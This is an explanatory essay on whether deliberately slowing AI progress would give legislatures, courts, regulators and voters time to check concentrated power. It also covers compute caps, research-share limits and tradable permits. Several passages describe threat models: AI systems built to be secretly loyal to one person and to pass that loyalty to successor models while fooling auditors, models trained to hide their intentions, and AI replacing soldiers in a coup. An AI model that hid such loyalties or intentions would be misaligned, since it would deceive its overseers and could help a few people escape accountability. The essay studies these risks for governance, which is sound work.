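# Slowing AI Development to Keep Checks on Power Effective

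## Why fast AI progress could outrun the checks on power

Legislatures, courts, regulators, competing firms and voters restrain powerful people, but they need months or years to do it. If AI systems improve much faster than these checks can respond, whoever controls the best systems might gain more power than anybody can take back. One proposal in AI governance is to deliberately slow AI progress so that these checks have time to catch up.

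In this debate, the frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Takeoff is the period, which may last months or decades, when AI goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is a very fast takeoff caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Nobody knows how far that loop would run. It could slow down, for instance, if advanced systems need so much computing power per problem that a developer can run only a few at once.

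Power concentration means a small group gains control over political, economic or military decisions that others can no longer contest. Power is very unequal today, but it is not that concentrated. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), written for the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

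### What the checks do and what they depend on

A legislature makes laws, controls public money and can investigate the executive. Courts can strike down an unlawful order or make a firm pay damages, though only after someone has brought a case, and appeals can add years. Regulators turn statutes into detailed rules, inspect companies and fine them. Competitors restrain a firm by giving its customers and staff somewhere else to go, which works only if a rival can keep up. Voters can dismiss a government, usually once every few years. Citizens also have rougher tools. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on how AI shifts the balance of power, lists protest, civil disobedience and the refusal of juries to convict.

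Checks on power work only as fast as the people who carry them out. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for the problem of technology speeding up while human thought and institutional timetables stay roughly the same. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At that rate, a government elected for four years would face about forty years of technical change before the next election.

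MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an illustration. If the crisis had run ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help a good deal by speeding up human decisions, but they still expect human brains and institutional calendars to cause delays.

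The checks also depend on whether large numbers of people obey or refuse orders. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers and officials to carry out the decision, and needs the population to keep working afterwards. A court has no army, so its ruling binds a government only because officials obey it. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave, describes this need for cooperation as a natural check on illegitimate power that AI could remove by doing the work itself. Large undertakings have needed many people. According to Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run.

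AI could weaken the checks on power by leaving them too little time to work, or by making the cooperation of ordinary people unnecessary. A slowdown directly addresses only the lack of time, so how much it would help depends on how a small group would come to power.

### Routes to concentrated power

A coup is the most direct way for a few people to use AI to escape the checks on power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this risk in detail. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. AI systems that replaced those soldiers would not necessarily be loyal to those institutions. A head of state could insist that military systems obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company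 could secretly build a system to advance one person's interests while appearing to serve its owner. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the strongest systems for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

A secret loyalty might spread from one generation of AI to the next. A chief executive could replace the company's engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to its successor, until the army bought equipment that the company's AI had designed. An outside auditor with weaker AI may well miss the secret loyalty. The plotters would not need the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country while other forces stood aside.

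This argument rests on scenarios, and Forethought acknowledges that they require systems far beyond those of early 2025. By then, researchers had trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. A more practical objection is that armies buy new technology slowly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar agreed that they often do, but found this worrying. An army that has held back for years has had little practice vetting AI, and competition with a rival could then make it buy a lot quickly.

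A group might also become so strong that it hardly needs to seize the state. Hadshar describes an economic version, "outgrowing the world", in which one company or country grows faster than everyone else for long enough to end up with more than 99% of resources. The faster it grows, the less time others have to respond. A firm that starts with 1% of world output must grow about 9,800-fold relative to everyone else to reach 99%. If it gains on the rest by 5% a year, that takes almost 190 years, and governments and rivals have that time to tax it, break it up or copy it. If it doubles relative to the rest every year, it takes about 13 years.

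The military version is similar. Raising a private army today takes many people a long time, and somebody would notice. Forethought imagines a company whose AI designs new weapons within months and robots then manufacture them, with no human employees to raise the alarm. Both versions assume that a company can quickly use better software to build factories and machines, and that competitors fail to catch up in the meantime. Hadshar calls the economic version quite speculative, which seems fair.

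Gradual disempowerment can happen without a sudden leap in AI ability or a plot to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Around 60% of American GDP goes to labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has pushed them to provide schools and extend political rights.

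As AI takes over the work, these reasons weaken. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose business to firms that drop it, and states feel the same pressure from rival states. People also can't count on one institution to rescue another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for a government to protect human workers. Elections might continue throughout, but their results would matter less and less.

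One objection is that retired and unemployed people already vote, so political rights do not rest on economic usefulness alone. States that rely on oil revenue offer a rough test. By Hadshar's approximate figures, oil supplies 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a full democracy. Norway had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived, which may have protected it, but it also depends on oil much less than the others do. The comparison is too small to separate these two explanations, and a state that drew nearly all its revenue from AI would be in a more extreme position than any of them.

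Kulveit and colleagues describe how power may pass to AI systems that nobody really directs, so the result is not always power concentration in the strict sense. Hadshar thinks this problem and power concentration overlap so much that it isn't important to treat them separately.

These routes depend on speed to very different degrees. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said that building a robot army in secret requires a really large intelligence explosion, and that outgrowing the world also depends on a big one. A head of state who fills the armed forces with personally loyal AI does not need one. He could buy from several evenly matched suppliers, provided that democratic institutions had already decayed and the companies did not jointly refuse to sell to him. The loss of economic leverage probably comes late and could be slow. Hadshar also suspects that control over information, through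 biased AI advisers or propaganda, matters more in a slower world, because that kind of power takes time to build. Slowing AI development would therefore give extra time to the people gathering power as well as to those trying to check it, which complicates the simplest case for going slow.

Still, Hadshar would expect institutions to respond in time if change continued at its present pace, though she finds that pace implausible even without an intelligence explosion. A slowdown might also help with gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Interrupting progress could postpone the point at which human labour stops mattering. The incentive to replace people with cheaper machines would remain, so the delay would help only if people used it to change how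 governments raise money and share power.

### A slowdown compared with direct safeguards

A slowdown alone would leave the same people in control of the leading AI systems, but it would give everyone else more time to find out what those people are doing, pass a law, bring a case or build a competing product. Forethought recommends many direct safeguards, which limit what the people in control can do with AI however fast it improves. Developers would log how staff use the strongest models, stop executives from getting unmonitored access, and let independent auditors check the models for secret loyalties. They would also share advanced capabilities with outside organizations so that no small group has sole access. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

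Some developers have begun to write rules against AI helping people seize power illegitimately. Anthropic tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. This rule is meant to restore the check that soldiers used to provide when they were reluctant to follow orders. But the company that writes the rule also trains the model, and could train another that doesn't follow it.

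The Institute for Law & AI earlier proposed that government AI systems should have to follow the law. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, its researchers accept that this is not enough, because the law always has loopholes and clever AI systems will be good at finding them.

Direct safeguards are also narrower than a slowdown. An audit for secret loyalties could stop a coup, but Hadshar sees little use for it against gradual disempowerment. But a good safeguard keeps working when progress is fast, and it can stop an abuse that a slowdown would merely delay. Safeguards and a slowdown can also support each other. Forethought warns that adequate rules may not be ready when dangerous capabilities arrive, because the rules are hard to write and the capabilities could come quickly. A slower pace would ease that problem. However, *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how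 governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide to do so.

Most proposals for a slowdown are meant instead to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people cannot stop them. The basic argument, which Carlsmith gives in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and developers who do not have that time may build something that destroys humanity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, likewise wants slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Those risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Concentrated power comes up mainly as a reason not to abandon AI, since doing so could leave the technology to authoritarian states.

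One exception is a plan from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries.

A slowdown that helps against loss of control may do little for the checks on power, or even harm them. Carlsmith, who supports restraint on safety grounds, calls the direction of its effect on power concentration "quite unobvious" for some kinds of restraint. One reason is that a slowdown can give a great deal of power to whoever runs it. Another is that safety researchers and public institutions need different things from the extra time. If a company quietly holds back a new model for six months, its researchers get six more months to study it, but a legislature that doesn't know about the model can't make use of the delay.

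## How extra time could protect those checks

Laws and court rulings come some time after the problems they address, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. If AI capability doubles every *d* months and a check takes *T* months to respond, capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before the response arrives.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that one measure of capability was doubling about every 3.6 months in late 2026. Most provisions of the draft US SAFE AI Act would start after an 18-month wait, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). At that pace, capability on this measure would double five times during the wait, making AI 32 times as capable. If a slowdown stretched the doubling time to 12 months, capability would grow only 2.8-fold.

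| Time the check needs | Growth if AI doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if AI doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (an emergency order) | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 18 months (new rules) | 32-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 48 months (a four-year electoral term) | about 10,000-fold | 16-fold |

The 10,000 is only illustrative, since it assumes that the trend holds for four years. The pattern still suggests that a slowdown would help voters and appeal courts a great deal, but would matter little to a regulator who can act within three months and so faces similar AI at either speed.

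Speeding up an institution helps as much as slowing AI by the same factor. If a legislature cut its response time from 18 months to nine, AI would grow 5.7-fold in the meantime, the same as if the legislature still took 18 months but AI's doubling time rose to 7.2 months. Some checks can speed up, for example by hiring technical staff or preparing rules in advance. Others can't speed up much without defeating their purpose. Trials need time for both sides to gather evidence, and elections need time for the opposition to make its case.

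The formula also holds the doubling time constant, but in an intelligence explosion it would shrink. If it fell from 3.6 months to 1.8 halfway through an 18-month response, capability would grow about 180-fold rather than 32-fold.

### From capability to power

More capable AI does not defeat a check by itself. Suppose a company develops a model that can break into most government networks. To gain power from the model, the company has to use it and secure what it gains before anyone with authority steps in. The check works if regulators find out what the model can do, agree on a response and enforce it before the company finishes.

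Slowing AI helps the regulators because their rule still fits the models in use when it takes effect, and because the company waits longer for a better model that might help it get around the rule. How much this helps depends on what the company still needs in order to take control. If it would have to spend three years winning over army officers, an 18-month response is quick enough without any slowdown. If a single model would let its owner take control within a week, no legislature could respond once the model existed, and a slowdown would only delay the model's arrival.

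Extra time seems most valuable against plans that need several more generations of AI, such as the secret loyalties that Forethought thinks one model might pass to the next. A plan that needs five more doublings would take 18 months at the 3.6-month pace and five years at the 12-month pace, so the slower pace would give outsiders three and a half more years to discover it.

### What the doubling time measures

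The 3.6-month figure describes how fast AI time horizons are growing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs to complete tasks on which the model would have a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled people to attempt a large set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times, fits a curve of the model's success rate against human completion time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

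The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

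In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks. The trend looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. Small errors in the doubling time still matter because the formula puts it in an exponent. With a 10% error, the 32-fold growth could be as low as 23-fold or as high as 47-fold.

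It's harder to say what 32-fold growth amounts to, because equal multiples can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. A METR note (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software, and gave one Claude model a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

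Above all, a time horizon does not measure power, which also depends on how many copies of a model its owner can run, what money and weapons the owner has, and who follows the owner's orders. A company with slightly weaker models but ten times as many chips as a rival could be the more dangerous of the two. Better AI also probably adds to power unevenly. One doubling of the time horizon might change nothing for a year, and the next might let a model break into a military network that no earlier model could enter. So the formula is useful for comparing speeds, but it can't show when a check will fail.

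### Who falls behind and who catches up

The same arithmetic applies to the gap between developers. If AI capability doubles every 3.6 months, a developer with a six-month lead has models about 3.2 times (2^(6/3.6)) as capable as the next developer's. The effect of a slowdown on this gap depends on which developers it slows.

If it slows everyone equally, to a doubling every 12 months, the leader stays 3.2 times ahead, but the follower needs 20 months instead of six to reach the leader's current level. Legislators get their extra time, but competition becomes a slower check because the leader can offer something nobody else can match for 20 months. In that time, the leader could lock in customers, win government contracts and lobby against the rules that legislators are writing.

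If the limit applies only at the frontier, so that nobody may go beyond the leader's present level, the leader stops while the follower continues at its old pace and catches up within six months. If the leader instead slows to a 12-month doubling time and the follower doesn't slow, the gap closes in just under nine months. The AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown relies on this kind of catch-up.

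Two policies that both slow AI down can therefore have opposite effects on the distribution of power. An equal slowdown preserves the ranking and lengthens the lead, whereas a limit at the frontier lets the followers catch up with the leader. The frontier limit is good for accountability if the followers are rival firms that answer to the same courts, and possibly bad if they are not. The calculation may overstate how fast followers would move, because they often learn by imitating the leader and might slow down once it stopped giving them anything new to imitate.

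Without a slowdown, gaps between AI developers could widen on their own. If two developers started with equal capability, and AI helped one double its capability every 3.6 months while the other took 7.2 months, the faster one would be 5.7 times as capable as the other after 18 months. Whether anything like this is happening depends on how much AI already speeds up its own development.

### How fast AI is improving now

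The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate rests mainly on an Anthropic index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its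 models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models, so the lower figure does not show that Anthropic is pulling away from other developers.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

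Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but it means legislators have to rely on METR's judgement about whether a slowdown is urgent.

News of this kind also arrives late. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in early November, nearly four months later. At the current pace, about one doubling would pass before a legislature could begin to respond.

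Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration in the company's AI research and development overall. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), an article in Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

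In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His remark sounds less calm than Google's report, but both can be true. AI might have started to help more after October, or it might speed up many steps without speeding up the whole process much, if people still have to choose the experiments and put the results together. The report seems the better guide to the period it covers because it draws on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu's remark came without a figure.

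Some of the recent acceleration in AI progress comes from sources other than AI doing AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Acceleration from a one-off improvement like this could fade, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep progress accelerating.

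Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the usual charts exaggerate what AI can do. He compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on the work that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. The METR-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete at an 80% success rate were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. Still, the real-world figures are rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

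AI is weakest where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. METR still rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

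Hacking ability may grow about as fast as in the charts, because a model gets clear feedback on whether it has broken into a computer. Planning a coup or managing a political alliance offers far less feedback, so those skills probably take much longer than 3.6 months to double. The checks may therefore have less time to prepare for hacking than for coups or political maneuvering.

### What a slowdown needs in order to work

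Checks on power often fail for reasons other than the speed of AI development, the problem a slowdown is meant to address. A legislature may not act because its majority supports the person gathering power, and a regulator may lack the authority to inspect a company. More time would not solve either problem unless an election or a new law came in the meantime.

Power could also become dangerously concentrated without superintelligence. As Hadshar pointed out, a head of state could fill the armed forces with loyal AI without any intelligence explosion. Suppose this requires AI eight times as capable as today's, which is three doublings away. That AI would arrive in about 11 months at the current pace and in three years if capability doubled every 12 months, so a slowdown would still add about two years. But if today's models are already good enough, slowing their successors would not prevent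 this. Only rules about who may use AI, and for what, would help. This is a strong reason to start any slowdown early and not to rely on it alone.

A slowdown also has to bind the people who might seize power. This is hard to ensure because the most likely candidates are heads of government and executives of leading AI companies, who would have a large say in how any slowdown worked. A government might exempt its military, for example, or a company might stop releasing models but keep improving them internally.

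A slowdown that exempts one developer could be worse for preventing power concentration than no slowdown. Suppose several developers have equally capable models, and all but one slow from a 3.6-month doubling time to a 12-month one. After 18 months, the exempt developer's model would be 11 times as capable as any of the others, whereas without the slowdown they would all still be equal. The exemption is especially dangerous if it goes to whoever already commands the army.

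Finally, the checks must not decay during the extra time. With a 12-month doubling time, a check's response time would have to lengthen from 18 months to 60 before AI again grew 32-fold during the response. That margin is ample for ordinary problems such as an understaffed regulator, but slower AI progress offers no protection if a check stops working completely, as when a government ignores its courts.

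Existing models could do some of that damage. A government could use them to monitor journalists or produce propaganda. Companies could keep replacing workers with them, which would weaken the economic leverage that Kulveit and colleagues think keeps states responsive. A limit on new models would not prevent these uses and would give them more time to take effect.

### Whether slow adoption already gives enough time

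Some researchers doubt that society needs a deliberate slowdown. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new capability changes the world only after people build products around it and organizations learn to use them. This usually takes decades. Factories took a long time to benefit from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and rearrange the work. Where mistakes can cause serious harm, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

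If this is right, the formula should instead compare legislators' response time with the pace of adoption, and legislators may already be fast enough by that measure. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers, partly because this would concentrate power.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by the AI Futures Project and the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that people have taken up AI unusually fast, often without waiting for their employers to approve it. It adds that the most important step in the project's forecasts, using AI to do AI research, takes place inside a few companies that are keen to adopt their own products, so slow adoption in hospitals or factories would not delay it.

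METR's findings at Anthropic support the reply on this point, since a developer's own models seem to have sped up its work within months. But gaining power takes more than research. A company that wants to outgrow the world has to build factories, and a leader who wants an automated army has to buy and test equipment. Slow adoption hinders both. It hinders a small group using a secret model for hacking or political strategy much less, because nobody outside the group has to adopt anything.

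Members of both camps agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, such monitoring might be most of what is needed to protect the checks. If they are wrong, governments would see the problem but have little time to respond.

### The cost of delay

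Slower progress also delays the benefits of AI. With a 12-month doubling time, AI would need five years to make the gains it would otherwise make in 18 months. Around 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could soon prevent a sizable share of those deaths, tens of millions more people might die because of a delay of three and a half years.

Nick Bostrom (2026) examines this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without a medical breakthrough. When he counts only the interests of people who already exist, accepting a high chance of catastrophe is often better in his models than waiting a long time. Under many assumptions, it is best to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom also warns that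 a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

People who give weight to future generations will accept a longer delay, because a lasting dictatorship would harm far more people than waiting a few years would. Power concentration also weakens Bostrom's case for haste, which is based on the interests of people alive today. They would benefit from a cure for ageing only if whoever controlled it decided to share it.

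Pausing briefly just before the most dangerous step, as Bostrom suggests, also appeals as a way to protect checks on power, because it sacrifices much less than years of slow progress would. But a few months is too short for a legislature that needs 18, so it would have to write most of its rules before the pause began.

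## Capping computing power

Governments can limit computing power, or compute, more easily than they can limit what an AI model will be able to do, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Compute is also easier to control than the spread of ideas and software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons: large computing projects are hard to hide, suppliers can keep chips from particular customers, operations can be counted, and very few companies make the necessary equipment.

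Carlsmith names two of these companies: ASML in the Netherlands, whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Sites of this size use roughly as much electricity as a million American homes.

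The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 of these per second. A compute cap could take four main forms.

| Kind of cap | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per training run | The compute that goes into one model | The number of models, experiments and running copies |
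| Research share | The part of a company's compute that it spends on developing AI | The company's total compute |
| Total chips | Everything a company or country can compute at once | How it divides that compute between uses |
| Tradable permits | The combined compute of all participants | How much any one participant can buy |

### Limits on a single training run

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap of the first kind in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. No more than 10^27 FLOP could go into any model's output, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report the totals for any model above 10^25 FLOP. In the *Appendixes*, he suggests that the US government could first ask companies to stop larger training runs, then set up registration and chip controls within about a year, and then negotiate an international agency with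 the power to lower or raise the limits.

A cap like this needs a rule about which computation counts. Otherwise a developer could train a large model, use its answers to teach a small one, and report only the small one's training. This technique, called distillation, can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Aguirre would therefore count every computation that could have changed the model's output, including the teacher's training. He would not count computation used for trial models that people examined and threw away, so the cap would not limit how many experiments a company could run.

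The training cap would probably already affect the leading developers. Bornstein and Bedi wrote in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (January 2026) that the largest training runs were approaching 10^27 FLOP, and Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. The speed limit is much looser. Aguirre estimates in *Close the Gates* (2024) that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person. His limit would let a model of that size process text at least 10,000 times faster than a person.

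A cap on training runs limits the leader first. A rival whose largest run used a fifth as much compute could reach the cap about a year later if its runs kept growing fivefold a year, as is usual, after which both would face the same limit. But the leader would still have more chips. At half its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 operations in about 15 days, so its owner could finish roughly 24 maximum-sized runs a year. A company with a twentieth as many chips could finish one, and could run only a twentieth as many copies of the resulting model. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, describes a stricter cap on each developer's total compute over a period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month.

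Trade secrets would also matter more under such a cap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A follower could match the leader's compute and still have a much weaker model, and inspectors can't count secret methods the way they can count chips. The same study attributes progress at the frontier mainly to larger training runs, which is a good reason to expect this cap to slow the leaders.

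In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre treats the cap as the first step toward spreading power, because AI smarter than people could replace whole groups of them. He doesn't expect the cap to do this by itself, so he would then add public or non-profit AI developers and wider ownership of AI companies.

### Thresholds in current law

The compute thresholds now in law determine which developers have extra duties, but they don't limit how much compute a developer can use. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it would do so because of the model's risk,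 not the amount of compute used to train it.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents and publish information about new models, and the largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not limit how large a model they may train. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, also required reporting above 10^26 FLOP.

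Bornstein and Bedi cite the European law and the American order as precedents for regulating AI through FLOP counts, but they are precedents for counting computing power, not for limiting it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) likewise describes statutory thresholds as a way to decide which models face requirements. Counting still helps the slow-acting checks a little, because a regulator who knows about a large model early can begin work early.

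Duties of this kind probably favour incumbents less than a licence would. A small developer below the threshold has no duties, whereas a licensing system can make it wait for permission that a large company's lawyers obtain quickly. But a fixed threshold will exempt fewer developers as training compute grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer at a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 17 months.

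### Limits on research computing

Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. He thinks it would be much better for the world if these companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. The rule would encourage that order, because AI systems that do AI research need compute to run and to test their ideas.

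The 20% rule can also weaken competition by widening the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader has a million chips and spends 60% of them on research, while a young challenger has 100,000 chips, few customers, and spends 90% on research. The leader has 6.7 times as much research compute. Under the 20% rule, the leader keeps 200,000 research chips and the challenger 20,000, so the leader has 10 times as much. An exemption for small companies would fix this, but it would also let them grow faster until they reached the limit.

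The rule also doesn't stop research compute from growing. Cutting the leader's research share from 60% to 20% reduces its research compute by two thirds. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year. If the leader's total compute then grew at that rate, it would make up the loss in about 14 months.

Regulators would also have to decide who counts as a customer. Two AI companies could sell each other most of their capacity and use it for research. A company could count its own engineers' use of its coding model as ordinary product use. The rule would have to depend on what people do with the compute, which is much harder to check than the number of chips in a building.

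### Limits on total chips

A cap on the total computing power of the chips someone owns avoids that problem because it covers every use. Barnett's example is a limit of 5,000 trillion operations per second, which would let someone own five H100s or 16 of the older A100s. Limits for AI companies would be far higher, but they should also be set in operations per second, since a limit on the number of chips would allow more computing power with each new generation.

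A cap on computing power is probably the most direct way to limit the power a company gets from compute, because it restricts both what the company can train and how many copies of a model it can run. It is also the measure that most helps companies behind the leader. With a limit of 500,000 H100-equivalents per company, the owner of Colossus 2 would have to switch off or sell two thirds of that site, while a rival with 100,000 could grow fivefold. The leader would have strong reasons to split into several legal entities or rent chips from others, so the limit would have to cover rented chips and companies under common control.

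A limit on each country's computing power could be proportional to current holdings, which would preserve the ranking of countries, or equal for all, which would let weaker countries catch up. Either way, each government must divide its quota among domestic users. A head of state could deny computing power to companies that refused to cooperate, or reserve most of the quota for the army. Power inside the country could then become more concentrated even though the national limit held. Export controls resemble a country cap that one state imposes on another. Any enforceable chip limit requires some surveillance of who owns and uses the chips.

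### Tradable permits

With tradable permits, a regulator fixes the total amount of compute and lets companies buy and sell the right to use it. The AI Futures Project's plan includes such a scheme between countries. The regulator must decide who gets the permits at the start.

Suppose a leader uses 70 units of compute, a follower 20 and a newcomer 10, and a regulator cuts the total from 100 units to 60. The regulator could give out permits in proportion to past use, give each company an equal share, or auction them. Suppose also that permits trade freely at $100 million a unit, and that the leader ends up with 45 units, the follower with 10 and the newcomer with 5 because the leader earns the most from extra compute.

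| Rule | Permits at the start (leader, follower, newcomer) | Permits after trading | Leader | Follower | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 42, 12, 6 | 45, 10, 5 | pays $0.3bn | receives $0.2bn | receives $0.1bn |
| Equal shares | 20, 20, 20 | 45, 10, 5 | pays $2.5bn | receives $1bn | receives $1.5bn |
| Auction | none | 45, 10, 5 | pays $4.5bn | pays $1bn | pays $0.5bn |

Whether permits are allocated by past use, in equal shares or by auction, the leader ends up with 75% of the compute, up from 70%. The three rules differ in who gets the money. Allocation by past use is best for incumbents because the leader gets $4.2 billion worth of permits free. Under equal shares, the leader pays its rivals, and in an auction everyone pays the state.

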